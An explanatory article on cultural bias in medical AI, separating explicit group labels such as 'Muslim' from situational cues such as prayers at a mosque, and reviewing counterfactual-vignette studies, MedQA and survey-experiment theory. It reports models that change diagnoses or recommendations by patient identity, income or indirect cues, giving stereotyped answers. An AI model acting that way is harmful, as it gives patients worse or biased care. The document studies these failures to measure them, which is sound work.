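# Cultural bias in medical AI: group labels and situational details as separate sources of error

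## Two ways a patient's culture enters a case description

Cultural bias in medical AI loosely refers to errors that an AI system makes, or makes more often, because of a patient's cultural background. Current research deals mostly with large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and write replies to what users enter. Doctors and patients now ask them medical questions. A patient's culture can enter such a question in two ways. The writer can name the patient's group ("a Muslim man") or mention a detail of the patient's life that suggests it, such as prayers at a mosque. Most tests change only the group label, or change the label and the detail together, so their results don't show which of the two caused an error.

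### One patient, four versions

Medical exams and tests of medical AI both rely on the vignette, a short written patient case, usually with a question and answer options after it. Here is an invented one:

> A 34-year-old man comes to the emergency department with abdominal pain. The pain began yesterday evening. It was around his navel at first and has since moved to the lower right side. He feels sick and has not wanted to eat. His temperature is 38.1 °C, and the lower right abdomen hurts under pressure. What is the most likely diagnosis? (A) Kidney stone (B) Acute appendicitis (C) Gastroenteritis (D) Peptic ulcer

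Three more versions differ from it only in the opening words, in the sentence about when the pain began, or in both.

| Version | Opening words | Start of the pain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A 34-year-old man | The pain began yesterday evening. |
| Identifier only | A 34-year-old Muslim man | The pain began yesterday evening. |
| Contextual cue only | A 34-year-old man | The pain began yesterday evening, while he was waiting for prayers to start at the mosque. |
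| Both | A 34-year-old Muslim man | The pain began yesterday evening, while he was waiting for prayers to start at the mosque. |

Appendicitis is the right answer in all four. Its textbook symptoms are fever, pain that moves from the navel to the lower right abdomen, and tenderness there. Neither the man's faith nor the place where he fell ill changes the diagnosis. The option that a test counts as correct is called the gold answer.

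The word "Muslim" is a cultural identifier because it explicitly names the patient's cultural, ethnic or religious group. The prayers at the mosque are a contextual cue, a situational detail that belongs to a culture but names no group. Each altered version is a counterfactual variant, a copy of the plain version in which the tester changes one chosen detail (two in the last version) and keeps the clinical facts. Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri (2026), in *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs*, distinguished identifiers from contextual cues for an experiment that varies the two separately.

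A careful test also needs a neutral control, a variant with added text that carries no cultural or clinical information, because any change in wording can change a model's answer. Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri used a sentence about the patient arriving with a relative and showing ID at registration. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on a suite of medical tests and shuffled the order of the answer options between runs, without changing anything about the patients. On one small test, the scores of the model Grok 4 differed by 0.11 (on a scale from 0 to 1) across shuffled runs and by 0.02 when the options stayed in place. If the neutral control lowers accuracy as much as adding the word "Muslim" does, culture is a poor explanation for the drop.

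Real text doesn't divide as cleanly as the table. The word "mosque" almost names a religion, while "family gathering" barely suggests any particular group. The annotation rules in *ExCAM* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural awareness, accept both explicit and implicit signs, as long as a reader can infer from them which group the text is about. Linguists call the way such signs work indexicality, and *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) applies the concept to language models. For example, an American who calls a fizzy drink "pop" signals that they come from the Midwest. Once enough people have noticed, "Midwesterners say pop" becomes a common belief, and programs that collect cultural facts from written text pick up such beliefs, including stereotypes. A contextual cue may therefore bring a stereotype into a medical answer even though nobody named the group. A mention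 of a mosque suggests that the patient is Muslim, and the model may then draw on whatever its training text contained about Muslims.

### The exam questions behind the tests

In a typical test, a program sends the model a vignette, a list of possible answers and an instruction to choose one. The model returns a letter, sometimes after two or three sentences of explanation, and the program compares the letter with the answer key. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the two match.

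Many experiments on cultural cues take their vignettes from MedQA, a collection of questions from medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) assembled it in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* from real exams and mock tests that were free to read online. The English part has 12,723 questions, including 1,273 in the test set, each with four options and one correct answer. Some questions ask for a single fact, while others describe a patient and ask for the diagnosis, the best treatment or the next examination. A tester can rewrite the patient descriptions with cultural details.

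One of the paper's sample vignettes describes a 27-year-old man with pain on urination. When asked about travel, he mentions unprotected sex on a trip to Cancun. The gold answer is chlamydia. This detail of his life is relevant to the diagnosis, and exam writers often include such details as clues. A model trained on exam questions may therefore treat any unusual detail as evidence, including the mention of a mosque. An error on a contextual-cue variant could come from this habit or from a stereotype, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish between them.

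In 2020 the best program Jin and colleagues tried answered 36.7% of the English test questions correctly. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models in September 2026, and the two best reached 94.7%, against 87% for human experts and a pass mark of 60%. These high scores are weaker evidence of clinical ability than they look. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the answer options on MedQA and two similar tests, the mean accuracy of twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The models were probably also trained on some of the questions. From the answer options alone, the strongest could reconstruct about a quarter of the hidden questions, though some of that may be inference from distinctive options. This matters for cultural tests because any edit to a familiar vignette, cultural or not, may disrupt a model's recall of the original. A neutral control also helps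 to detect this effect.

The official answers can also be wrong. All twelve models missed 107 questions across four tests, and on 94 of those, at least eight models chose the same alternative to the official answer. Only 12 of the 107 came from MedQA, so the problem is small there. A larger limitation is that an ordinary MedQA score doesn't measure whether a model's answers stay the same when the patient's background changes. Warner and colleagues, whose suite includes MedQA, list limited evaluation of fairness among the suite's shortcomings.

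### Culture and its stand-ins

For *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) read 90 papers on culture in language models and found no explicit definition of culture in any of them. The usual rough idea is a way of life that sets one group of people apart from others. Nobody can measure a way of life directly, so researchers measure stand-ins, which Adilazuarda and colleagues call proxies of culture. Demographic proxies sort people by characteristics such as ethnicity, religion, race, language and region. Semantic proxies are things that people in a group do or value, such as food, etiquette or festivals. In a vignette, an identifier is a demographic proxy and a contextual cue is usually a semantic one.

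Region and language are the most common stand-ins for culture. Of the 90 papers Adilazuarda and colleagues examined, 37 used region, 35 used language and 17 used both. Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026), in *CultureMINE*, surveyed more than 375 papers and found that the makers of cultural datasets still rely more on coarse proxies than on frameworks from social science. Language is a practical choice because, as Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, every question arrives in some language, while the health system, local guidelines and beliefs behind it often go unstated. But a question in Spanish may come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. One culture can also use several languages, as *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) notes.

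Nationality is a convenient stand-in for culture because large surveys of values report their results by country. But nations are political units that contain many ways of life. Zhou and colleagues reviewed the limitations stated in 57 papers on culture and language technology. In 28% of the papers, these included a stand-in for culture that was too coarse to capture differences within a group.

Religion is closer to daily practice, through prayer, fasting and diet, but a Muslim from Jakarta and a Muslim from Sarajevo may have little in common beyond the faith, and either may observe it loosely. Ethnicity refers to shared descent and custom, but it is a poor guide to how many of those customs a particular patient keeps. Race is an even cruder category, which societies assign largely by appearance and ancestry. Adilazuarda and colleagues observe that studies using race mostly look for discrimination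 and pay little attention to how people in the group live.

In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) showed 110 people short statements about a "Person A" who has wrinkles, visits a temple or prays namaz (the Muslim ritual prayer), and asked which group, if any, came to mind. Sixty of the 140 statements drew substantial agreement, and these covered religion, region, caste, age, gender and social class. None of the statements about race, such as those about blue eyes, drew substantial agreement. Everyday details seem to signal religion much more readily than race, so results from tests of racial labels may not carry over to contextual cues.

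The choice of proxies for culture also reflects the concerns of the people who choose them. Adilazuarda and colleagues trace the usual list to Western debates about diversity and inclusion, which leave out caste, the hereditary ranking of groups in South Asia. Vedula and colleagues included caste among the six dimensions they tested, and it produced the most severe stereotyping. People also belong to several cultures at once, by profession, region, class and faith, and which one matters depends on the situation. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) describes proxies as useful as long as people don't mistake one for the whole of a culture. A medical test that inserts "a Muslim man" therefore measures how a model's answers respond to that phrase, which is narrower than how well the model serves Muslim patients.

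### Three failures under one name

The phrase "cultural bias" covers at least three failures that have little in common beyond the name.

A model shows spurious sensitivity when it changes its answer because of a detail that should not affect the answer. For example, it might change its diagnosis from appendicitis to gastroenteritis because the patient fell ill at a mosque.

Failure to adapt is the reverse error, in which a model gives the same answer even though the patient's culture or setting justifies a different one. Making the justified change is called cultural adaptation. For example, a model fails to adapt if it gives the American schedule for colorectal cancer screening to a patient whose country has a different guideline. Bui and colleagues cite research that found ChatGPT unreliable on this point.

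A coverage gap is missing knowledge or test items about a population or medical tradition. For instance, a patient may describe a treatment in terms from Traditional Chinese Medicine that the model may not recognize.

Zhou and colleagues list four things that people want from culturally aware systems. Two make up competence, which is the ability to adapt output and to discern when adaptation is out of place. The other two make up coverage, which is the range of cultures included and the depth of information about each. Spurious sensitivity is a failure of discernment. A system with excellent coverage could still have this problem, since the word "Muslim" can distort a model's answer only if the model has learned something about Muslims.

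Fixing one kind of error can therefore worsen another. Training a model to disregard cultural details should reduce spurious sensitivity, but it may also make the model worse at adapting its answers to a patient's culture when it should. Adding training data about a neglected group would fill a coverage gap, but the model might also learn new stereotypes from it. Specialists disagree about how often a patient's culture should change a medical answer.

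The plain version of a vignette helps explain a model's error. If the model answers the plain version correctly but fails on the cultural variant, it had the medical knowledge, and spurious sensitivity is the more likely explanation. If it fails on both, the item provides no evidence that culture played a part. This method works only if the correct answer is the same for both versions. A clinician has to check every variant, because a cultural detail that bears on the illness can justify a different answer, which would then be scored as an error.

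### Why the source of an error matters

Developers train models to respond cautiously to the name of a patient's cultural group, and a hospital can delete that name from notes before a model receives them. Either of these common fixes can leave errors caused by situational details uncorrected.

Evidence about cautious training comes mainly from outside medicine. Vedula and colleagues gave models questions that the text did not contain enough information to answer, so any choice between two people rested on a stereotype. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, declined to choose when the text described someone as Muslim or named him Mohammed, but gave the stereotypical answer when the text described a person who prays five times a day. Across the study's open-weight models, which anyone can download, bias was more than six times higher with indirect cues than with explicit labels. Medical studies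 have found similar patterns. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) reports that the leading models now look fairly even-handed when a tester changes stated demographics, but that stigmatizing language in a clinical note still skews their judgments. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that clinical models lose accuracy when patients describe their illness in their own way, even without any mention of race or income.

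A test of labels also cannot predict the effect of other cues. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice. The requests signalled the user's race or gender by a first name, a dialect, earlier conversation or an outright statement. The researchers measured how each cue changed the answers compared with the same request without a cue. The changes depended more on how a request signalled race than on which race it signalled. They correlated at about 0.98 between Black and White users when the type of cue was the same, but at only about 0.66 between different types of cue for the same racial group. The study used American racial categories, and no one has shown that the same figures hold for religious or cultural groups.

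In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed words such as "Black", "African-American" and "Caucasian" from the nursing notes of nearly 58,000 patients at two hospitals, in Boston and New York. They then trained models to tell Black from White patients using the remaining text. Given one Black and one White patient, the best model would correctly identify which was which 83% of the time in Boston and 78% in New York, compared with 50% for guessing. The 42 physicians they surveyed could not reliably tell patients' race from the same redacted notes. In a simulation, models trained on redacted notes still reproduced existing biases in treatment.

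The study covers race in one country, and its models had all of a patient's nursing notes, far more text than a vignette offers. It also shows why deleting more words is not a simple solution. Some of the words that indicated race were medical terms a doctor needs, such as those for sickle cell disease, while others were subjective, such as "difficult" or "demanding". California's rules for race-blind criminal charging raise the same problem. They require race-related information to be removed from police reports, but *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) points out that some informative details, such as a victim's words in African-American Vernacular English, should probably stay because prosecutors need an unaltered set of facts. In the invented vignette, deleting "Muslim" would not harm the diagnosis, but the sentence about the mosque also records when the pain began, which the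 doctor needs to know.

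## When a cultural detail should change a medical answer

The appendicitis vignette is an easy case because no cultural detail in it should change the answer. Other cases are harder because national guidelines differ, some diseases are more common in some populations, and a religious fast can cause symptoms. Bui and colleagues found that researchers in multilingual medical AI fall into two camps, which rarely respond to each other's arguments. One camp takes the consistency view, that the same medical facts call for the same answer whatever the patient's language or culture. The other takes the adaptation view, that the right answer may differ between settings.

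### The case for each view

A drug acts the same way whether the patient speaks Hindi or English. If a model recommends it in one language and warns against it in the other, one of the answers is probably wrong. The differences researchers find between languages often look like worse care. Bui and colleagues cite an experiment in which Xu and Hu (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen3 mental health tasks in Chinese and in English. The Chinese prompts led to more stigmatizing judgments and lower estimates of the severity of patients' depression, which would be hard to defend as sensitivity to Chinese culture. The same reasoning supports tests that add a patient's ethnicity or religion to an otherwise identical question and treat any change in the answer as bias.

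The weak point of the consistency view is the choice of reference answer. Medical questions are scarce in most languages, so test makers usually translate existing ones and keep the official answers. MedExpQA and CasiMedicos, for instance, both translate a Spanish licensing exam into other languages and keep the Spanish physicians' answers, without consulting physicians from other countries. A model can therefore lose marks for an answer that is correct where the language is spoken.

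Supporters of adaptation can point out that doctors with the same research still follow different guidelines. For osteoporosis, a well-studied disease, the American guideline estimates fracture risk from bone density and a calculator with about ten variables, while German-speaking countries use a tool with about fifty variables besides bone density, age and gender. A patient could in principle qualify for treatment under only one of these guidelines. Bui and colleagues attribute such differences to economic conditions, social factors and preferences as well as to evidence. They also cite research in which HealthBench, a large medical test, marked culturally appropriate answers as wrong, and a study in which models defaulted to Western treatments where African herbal medicine was the local norm.

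A model can also adapt how it delivers advice without changing the medical content. Bui and colleagues describe workshops across Latin America in which citizens and health professionals told Peters and colleagues (2025) that good advice has to fit how families make decisions together, what care costs and how far away the clinic is. Someone who favours consistency could accept this kind of adaptation, since the diagnosis stays the same.

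The two views conflict less when applied to one question at a time. An explanation of how a drug works should stay the same across cultures, while advice on when to start screening for cancer should often be adapted. Bui and colleagues found no test that marks which of its questions need consistent answers and which need adapted ones. They also found no study of whether patients fare better with consistent or adapted answers, so each side is relying on an assumption about what helps people.

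### What 348 professionals prefer

Bui and colleagues surveyed professionals in medicine, anthropology and natural language processing (the field that produces language models). All were citizens of Germany, Spain or the United States, or worked in one of those countries. They read that automated systems sometimes answer the same medical question differently in different languages, then chose between two positions. One was that language should not influence the answer, which should rest only on current scientific knowledge. The other was that language is part of cultural identity, which brings its own ideas of illness and healing, so the answer should follow the medical practices of the language's culture.

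| Profession | Germany | Spain | United States | Total | Chose consistency (average of the three countries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 60 | 57 | 53 | 170 | 54% |
| Natural language processing | 53 | 21 | 47 | 121 | 61% |
| Anthropology | 17 | 20 | 20 | 57 | 19% |

Anthropologists favoured adaptation in every country, by at least three to one. The other two professions were split. Among medical respondents, 65% chose consistency in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States. Only the German figure differed significantly from an even split, and the gap between Germany and the United States was also statistically significant. Bui and colleagues suggest that American clinicians are more aware of cultural differences, and they note that American medical journals publish a larger share of articles on culture than Spanish or German ones. With only three countries, the match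 between journal content and survey answers could easily be a coincidence.

The survey is weaker evidence about doctors than its headline suggests. The medical group was open to people in any medical occupation, and 35 of the 53 Americans gave a bachelor's degree, vocational training or high school as their highest qualification, so many of them were probably not physicians. The question was also about language, so respondents who think culture matters in medicine but language is a poor guide to it had no good option. Eight people made roughly this point in the comments. The most common comment, from 13 of the 44 people who left a relevant one, was that the medical content should stay the same but how it is communicated may change. All three countries are wealthy and Western, and support for adaptation may be higher where traditional medicine has a larger role in care.

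Asking language models is no substitute for asking people. When Bui and colleagues prompted eleven open-weight models to answer as medical professionals, the models chose consistency 84% of the time, compared with 54% for the human respondents. Changing the country where the prompt said they worked made little difference.

### How far a patient's group can shift a diagnosis

Testers call a cultural detail non-decisive if it should leave the correct answer unchanged. Whether a detail meets that condition is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a patient has either disease A or disease B. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the odds between them:

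odds of A against B = (how common A is ÷ how common B is) × (how likely the findings are with A ÷ how likely they are with B)

The relative frequency of the two diseases may depend on the patient's group. The strength of the clinical evidence is how many times as likely the findings are with one disease as with the other. If the diseases are equally common and the findings are 50 times as likely with A as with B, the odds are 50 to 1, and the probability of A is 50/51, or 98%. If B is three times as common as A in the patient's group, the odds fall to 50 to 3, but the probability of A is still 50/53, or 94%, so A is clearly the better answer.

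If the findings favour A by only 2 to 1, the same difference between groups matters much more. A has a probability of 67% before the difference is taken into account. Including it changes the odds to 2 to 3, so A drops to 40% and B becomes the better answer.

| Strength of the findings | Probability of A if both are equally common | Probability of A if B is three times as common |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 1 for A | 98% | 94% |
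| 2 to 1 for A | 67% | 40% |

Whether a detail is decisive therefore depends on the vignette. A detail that should not change the answer when the symptoms are textbook can change it when they are ambiguous. In general, the better answer changes from A to B when the group difference in favour of B is larger than the clinical evidence in favour of A. In the 50-to-1 case, switching to B is justified only if B is more than fifty times as common in the patient's group. A few inherited diseases differ that much between populations, but for most conditions the switch would be spurious sensitivity.

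The calculation also depends on the rest of the vignette. If B is more common in a group only because more of its members smoke, and the patient has never smoked, the group label adds no information and the model should ignore it. The effect of the label also depends on what the question asks. In the 50-to-1 case, the group difference raises the probability of B from 2% to nearly 6%. This doesn't change the most likely diagnosis, but it might change the best next step if B is quickly fatal and a cheap test can rule it out.

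A contextual cue can also be clinical evidence. For example, a vignette might describe a man with diabetes who takes insulin and faints in the late afternoon. If it mentions that he has fasted since dawn for Ramadan, low blood sugar becomes a much more likely explanation. The word "Muslim" alone would not establish that it was Ramadan or that he was fasting.

### When the country should decide the answer

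The right brain scan for a suspected stroke can depend on where the patient is treated. American hospitals usually begin with a CT scan, which quickly rules out bleeding so that doctors can start a drug to dissolve the clot. French and Korean hospitals put more weight on an early MRI scan, which helps establish the cause and predict recovery. Each hospital organizes its staff, equipment and timing around its choice, so a recommendation that is sound in Boston can disrupt care in Lille. It can also create legal risk, because French courts judge a doctor against what a reasonable clinician in France would do.

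Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, tested whether models can follow such local rules. They wrote 30 vignettes about imaging of the brain and nervous system. In each one, an American guideline conflicted with a guideline from France, Britain, Canada or a European society over whether to scan, which scan to use, when to do it or how. They gave the vignettes to three general models: OpenAI's o3 from the United States, Mistral Large from France and DeepSeek R1 from China. Two neuroradiologists judged which guideline each answer followed.

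When the prompt named no guideline, each of the three models followed the American one in 27 of the 30 cases. When the vignettes were translated into French, the models still followed it in 24 to 26 cases. The English result is hard to call an error, because the prompts did not indicate where the patient was. Even a French prompt does not establish that the patient is in France, and it gives no reason to follow a British guideline.

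The second part of the experiment is better evidence of a failure. Bazerbachi and colleagues told the models which guideline to use, so the right answer was no longer in doubt. They then tried two remedies: letting the models search the web and attaching the full text of the guideline.

| Model | Origin of the guideline | Correct out of 30: guideline named | With web search | With full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
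| o3 | United States | 23 | 27 | 30 |
| o3 | Elsewhere | 11 | 24 | 27 |
| Mistral Large | United States | 24 | 25 | 28 |
| Mistral Large | Elsewhere | 9 | 19 | 24 |
| DeepSeek R1 | United States | 26 | 24 | 28 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Elsewhere | 9 | 15 | 26 |

When given only a guideline's name, the models followed non-American guidelines about a third of the time. When given the full text, they did so in at least 24 of 30 cases, and the remaining gap between American and other guidelines was small enough to be chance. The models could evidently apply a foreign guideline when they had the text, so most of the original errors look like gaps in their knowledge of those guidelines. Bazerbachi and colleagues think this is probably because American sources dominate medical writing, which would explain why the French and Chinese models had the same preference. Medical specialization did not help MedGemma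 1.5, a small medical model from Google, which followed a named American guideline in 15 of 30 cases and a named foreign one in only 1.

These results warrant some caution. The three general models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The researchers ran the original prompts through a programming interface but tested the two remedies on the companies' public websites, so part of the improvement may come from that change. They also chose a specialty in which national guidelines often conflict. Finally, following the local guideline does not guarantee that the patient benefits. Bazerbachi and colleagues mention early evidence from clinics in Kenya that AI support reduced diagnostic errors even when its advice departed from local guidelines.

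In all 30 cases, the relevant fact is where the treatment takes place. A Moroccan-born patient in Lille should have the scan that French doctors recommend, as should a patient whose family has lived there for centuries. Describing a patient as "a French woman" in a vignette does not establish which country's guideline applies, since she may be in a hospital in Chicago. Much of the case for adaptation is about differences between health systems, and it gives little support to changing an answer because of a patient's ethnicity or religion.

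### Why the two kinds of cue are hard to separate

Even when no cultural detail should change the answer, a tester may want to know whether a group label or a situational detail caused an error. This is hard to determine because readers infer one from the other. A mention of a mosque suggests that a patient is Muslim, and the word "Muslim" suggests a way of life that may include prayer, fasting and no alcohol.

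Political scientists have studied the same problem in surveys. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) examines experiments in which people read a short scenario and the researcher varies one detail. Such an experiment isolates the detail's effect only if both versions leave readers with the same beliefs about everything else in the background, a condition called information equivalence. In the paper's notation, Z is the detail (1 if present, 0 if absent), Bᵢ is what reader i believes about the background, and the condition is Bᵢ(Z = 1) = Bᵢ(Z = 0) for every reader.

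Dafoe and colleagues found that changing one detail in an ordinary scenario can greatly change what readers assume about the rest. In 2015 they asked 3,080 Americans to read about an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some versions said the country was a democracy, and others said it was not. Readers then answered questions about ten features of the country as it had been ten years earlier, such as its wealth, religion and alliances. In the basic version, the two groups gave different answers on all ten. Those told it was a democracy were more likely to picture a rich, white, Christian country allied with the United States. Asking readers to treat the scenario as abstract did not help. Dafoe and colleagues explain the pattern with a "realistic Bayesian" reader, who knows roughly which features go together in the real world and fills in the missing ones accordingly.

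In another experiment, researchers varied the name of a fictional welfare applicant, for example between Emily and Latoya. The name changed what readers believed about the applicant's background as well as her race. When the researchers added an assessment of her quality as a worker, the name had less effect on beliefs about her work experience and criminal record, but it still affected whether readers thought she had grown up poor or was likely to have another child soon.

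Language models learn which words and facts occur together, so they may well fill in the background of a vignette as people in the survey did, though the survey did not test models. If the word "Muslim" leads a model to assume a particular diet, and that diet leads it away from appendicitis, then a variant with only a label has produced an error through an unstated contextual detail. Similarly, a variant that mentions only a mosque can produce an error through an unstated label if the model assumes that the patient is Muslim.

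Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, argue that researchers should treat race as a collection of separable elements, some of which an experiment can change. Scientific American's *How to Study Racial Disparities* lists skin color, dialect, neighborhood, genes, class, names and region of ancestry among these elements. A researcher cannot randomly assign a person's race but can randomly assign the name on a form. By the same logic, a religious label and a visit to a mosque are separate elements of the same bundle, and a tester can add either without the other.

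Cues differ in how strongly they imply the other traits associated with a group. According to Wasow and Sen's lecture slides, *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2025), about 90% of people with the surname Washington are Black, compared with 75% of those with the surname Jefferson. A vignette about a Mr. Jefferson therefore signals race less strongly than one about a Mr. Washington. Two contextual cues for the same religion could differ in the same way, so a small effect may mean only that the tester chose a weak cue.

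Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that such experiments do not isolate race. A counterfactual test compares two people who are identical except for race, but race is a social category with a long history, and it affects how others interpret everything else about a person. People interpret a hooded sweatshirt differently on a Black teenager than on a white one, so changing the race also changes the meaning of the clothes. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that experiments with matched applicants can provide evidence of discrimination. In her view, they do so because most people already believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment, a moral judgment that no experiment can supply.

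In reply, Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, argues that these experiments need to change only a signal of someone's race, not the race itself. Weinberger borrows Kohler-Hausmann's example of a society in which Royals wear purple capes and everyone else steps off the pavement for them. If people step aside for a commoner wearing a cape, the experiment has shown that they treat those they take to be Royals differently, even though the cape doesn't make her royal and the experiment can't explain why the society has Royals. Researchers rely on the same logic when they send employers identical résumés under typically Black or typically white names.

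Weinberger concedes that the method fails when there are too many signals to control. Academics restaged a 2016 presidential debate with a man playing Hillary Clinton and a woman playing Donald Trump, each copying the original words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than they had the real one, partly because he smiled so much. The result could not show whether viewers had judged Clinton by her gender, because a smile means something different on a man. The tester controls every word of a short vignette, so it is closer to a résumé than to a debate. Contextual cues still bring back some of the difficulty, because there is no natural limit to the details that could suggest a religion.

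Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) refine Kohler-Hausmann's earlier objection in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*. They argue that perceiving someone's race often includes perceiving other things about them, though they do not reject empirical tests of discrimination. They cite research in which typically Black names led people to assume lower social class or a criminal record. Researchers then have to decide whether those assumptions are part of the effect of race or a distortion to remove, and they cannot settle this from the data. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state what they take race to be and what treatment they consider fair.

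A medical vignette avoids part of this dispute because the gold answer defines correct treatment. If a model diagnoses gastroenteritis in a clear case of appendicitis, it is wrong whether it was reacting to the man's religion or to a diet it assumed he followed. The objection is stronger when a tester wants to attribute the error to one kind of cue. When the tester adds the word "Muslim", the measured effect includes everything the model infers from the word, and the same happens when the tester mentions the mosque. An experiment can compare those two effects, but it cannot separate the effect of a religion from the effect of the way of life the model associates with it.

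## Experiments that add only a group label

In the usual experiment on bias in medical AI, the tester adds a word or sentence naming the patient's group to a vignette that doesn't mention it, then compares the model's answers to the two versions. In the invented appendicitis case, the tester would add "Muslim" but not the mosque. Testers usually report the change in accuracy or the flip rate, which is the share of questions on which the model's answer changes.

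### From 100 vignettes to 1.7 million answers

Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Emerging Challenges in Personalized Medicine*, built an early version of this test from 100 MedQA vignettes. Two medical experts confirmed that the correct answers did not depend on the patient's ethnicity, sex or sexual orientation. A program then removed all gendered words and inserted labels ("a 23-year-old Black patient"), first names or combinations of them, which produced 16,700 questions. The two models tested were small and answered only about 40% of the questions correctly. One of them, QAGNN, changed 15 of its 100 answers when the patient was labelled "homosexual". It changed only 2 under an early form of neutral control, which replaced "patient" with "person".

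Accuracy fell by only 3 points although 15 answers changed, because six went from right to wrong, three from wrong to right, and six from one wrong option to another. The harmful flip rate, the share of originally correct answers that became wrong, was 6 out of 40, or 15%.

In *DiversityMedQA*, Rawat, Moon and colleagues (2024) applied the design to more than a thousand MedQA questions and five models. They put a line naming the patient's ethnicity at the start of each question and, in a separate set, swapped the patient's gender. They used GPT-4 to drop questions whose answers depended on the patient's group. It removed 608 of the 1,273 test questions from the ethnicity set, and the team had no medical professionals to check its choices. Four models showed no significant differences. The fifth, Llama3-8B, fell from 35.1% to 29.2% when the patient was African. Its accuracy also differed significantly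 under the other four labels, including "Caucasian". When the researchers took the majority of five answers, its accuracy fell by 3.0 points with "Caucasian" and 3.3 with "Native American". Since the model also did worse on white patients, it may be reacting partly to the extra line.

Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, introduced EquityMedQA, seven collections of questions designed to provoke biased answers. People rated free-text answers from Google's Med-PaLM 2. Two of the collections contain pairs of questions that differ in the patient's identity or in "other context", such as location, so their results don't separate the effect of group labels from that of context. Physicians reported bias in 13% of the hand-written pairs and health equity experts in 18%. When raters judged that both questions had the same ideal answer,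 they reported more bias if the model's two answers differed. Reported bias had no clear relation to the similarity of the model's answers when raters judged that the ideal answers differed. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that their rating method needs further work for these pairs, where cultural adaptation might be justified.

A 2025 study in Nature Medicine is the largest of these experiments. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), nine models assessed 1,000 emergency cases, each presented with 32 different patient backgrounds, and gave more than 1.7 million answers. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier, smaller version of the study. Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote 500 vignettes, and two physicians reviewed 200 of them. The models then judged how urgent each case was,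 which tests and what level of care the patient needed, and whether to recommend a mental health assessment. There was no gold answer, so the researchers measured how far the recommendations for each of 23 groups departed from those for a patient without a label.

The labels affected mental health recommendations most and urgency least. *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* (Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the published study as finding that patients from sexual and gender minorities received mental health recommendations six to seven times as often as was clinically appropriate. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further tests for low-income patients. The mere presence of a label cannot easily explain these opposite shifts, because both versions had one. The shifts are good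 evidence that the models responded to what the labels meant. It is less clear that every shift was an error. The models also recommended admission more often for homeless patients, and a doctor might reasonably hesitate to discharge someone who has nowhere to recover.

Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *MEDEQUALQA*, used pronouns as the group label. They started with 2,000 medical questions in which physicians had marked the decisive clinical details. They made versions with "he", "she" and "they", plus copies that each lacked one of those details, about 69,000 items in all. GPT-4.1 answered them, and a program scored how similar its explanations were in meaning, with 1 for identical. The averages were about 0.85, and 5% of pairs scored below roughly 0.73. In some of these pairs, the model stressed a different symptom or put the next steps in a different order. These scores are hard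 to interpret without the score for two explanations of the same question, since a model's wording is rarely identical from one run to the next.

Newer models still react to group labels under some conditions. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026) tests GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 radiology cases, each with eight combinations of race and sex. Ten differences between groups were significant with a basic prompt, but none were when the prompt asked the models to reason step by step.

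### Why testers rarely isolate context

Omar, Sorin and colleagues reviewed 24 studies published up to July 2024 (*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, 2025). Sixteen tested for gender bias and eleven for racial or ethnic bias. Their table of studies lists religion once and culture once, the latter for an experiment on translating kidney transplant information into Spanish. Young and Matthews observed in November 2026 that nearly all bias tests of clinical language models still state the patient's group explicitly (*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, 2026).

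Part of the reason these experiments add only a label is that a label is easy to insert. Shaier and colleagues could produce 167 versions of each vignette because "Black", "Asian" or "bisexual" can go in front of "patient" in almost any case. A contextual cue has to fit the story, so somebody has to write a suitable one for each vignette and decide where it belongs. Falling ill while waiting for prayers at a mosque, for example, would not suit a newborn or a patient who has been unconscious for three days.

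Researchers also already have data on race and gender. Omar and colleagues chose their 23 groups partly because earlier studies of health disparities had data on them. Testers can compare their results with existing data. Young and Matthews, for example, could compare their models with decades of research showing that American doctors undertreat pain in Black and Hispanic patients. No comparable data exist for details such as evening prayers, herbal remedies and family meals.

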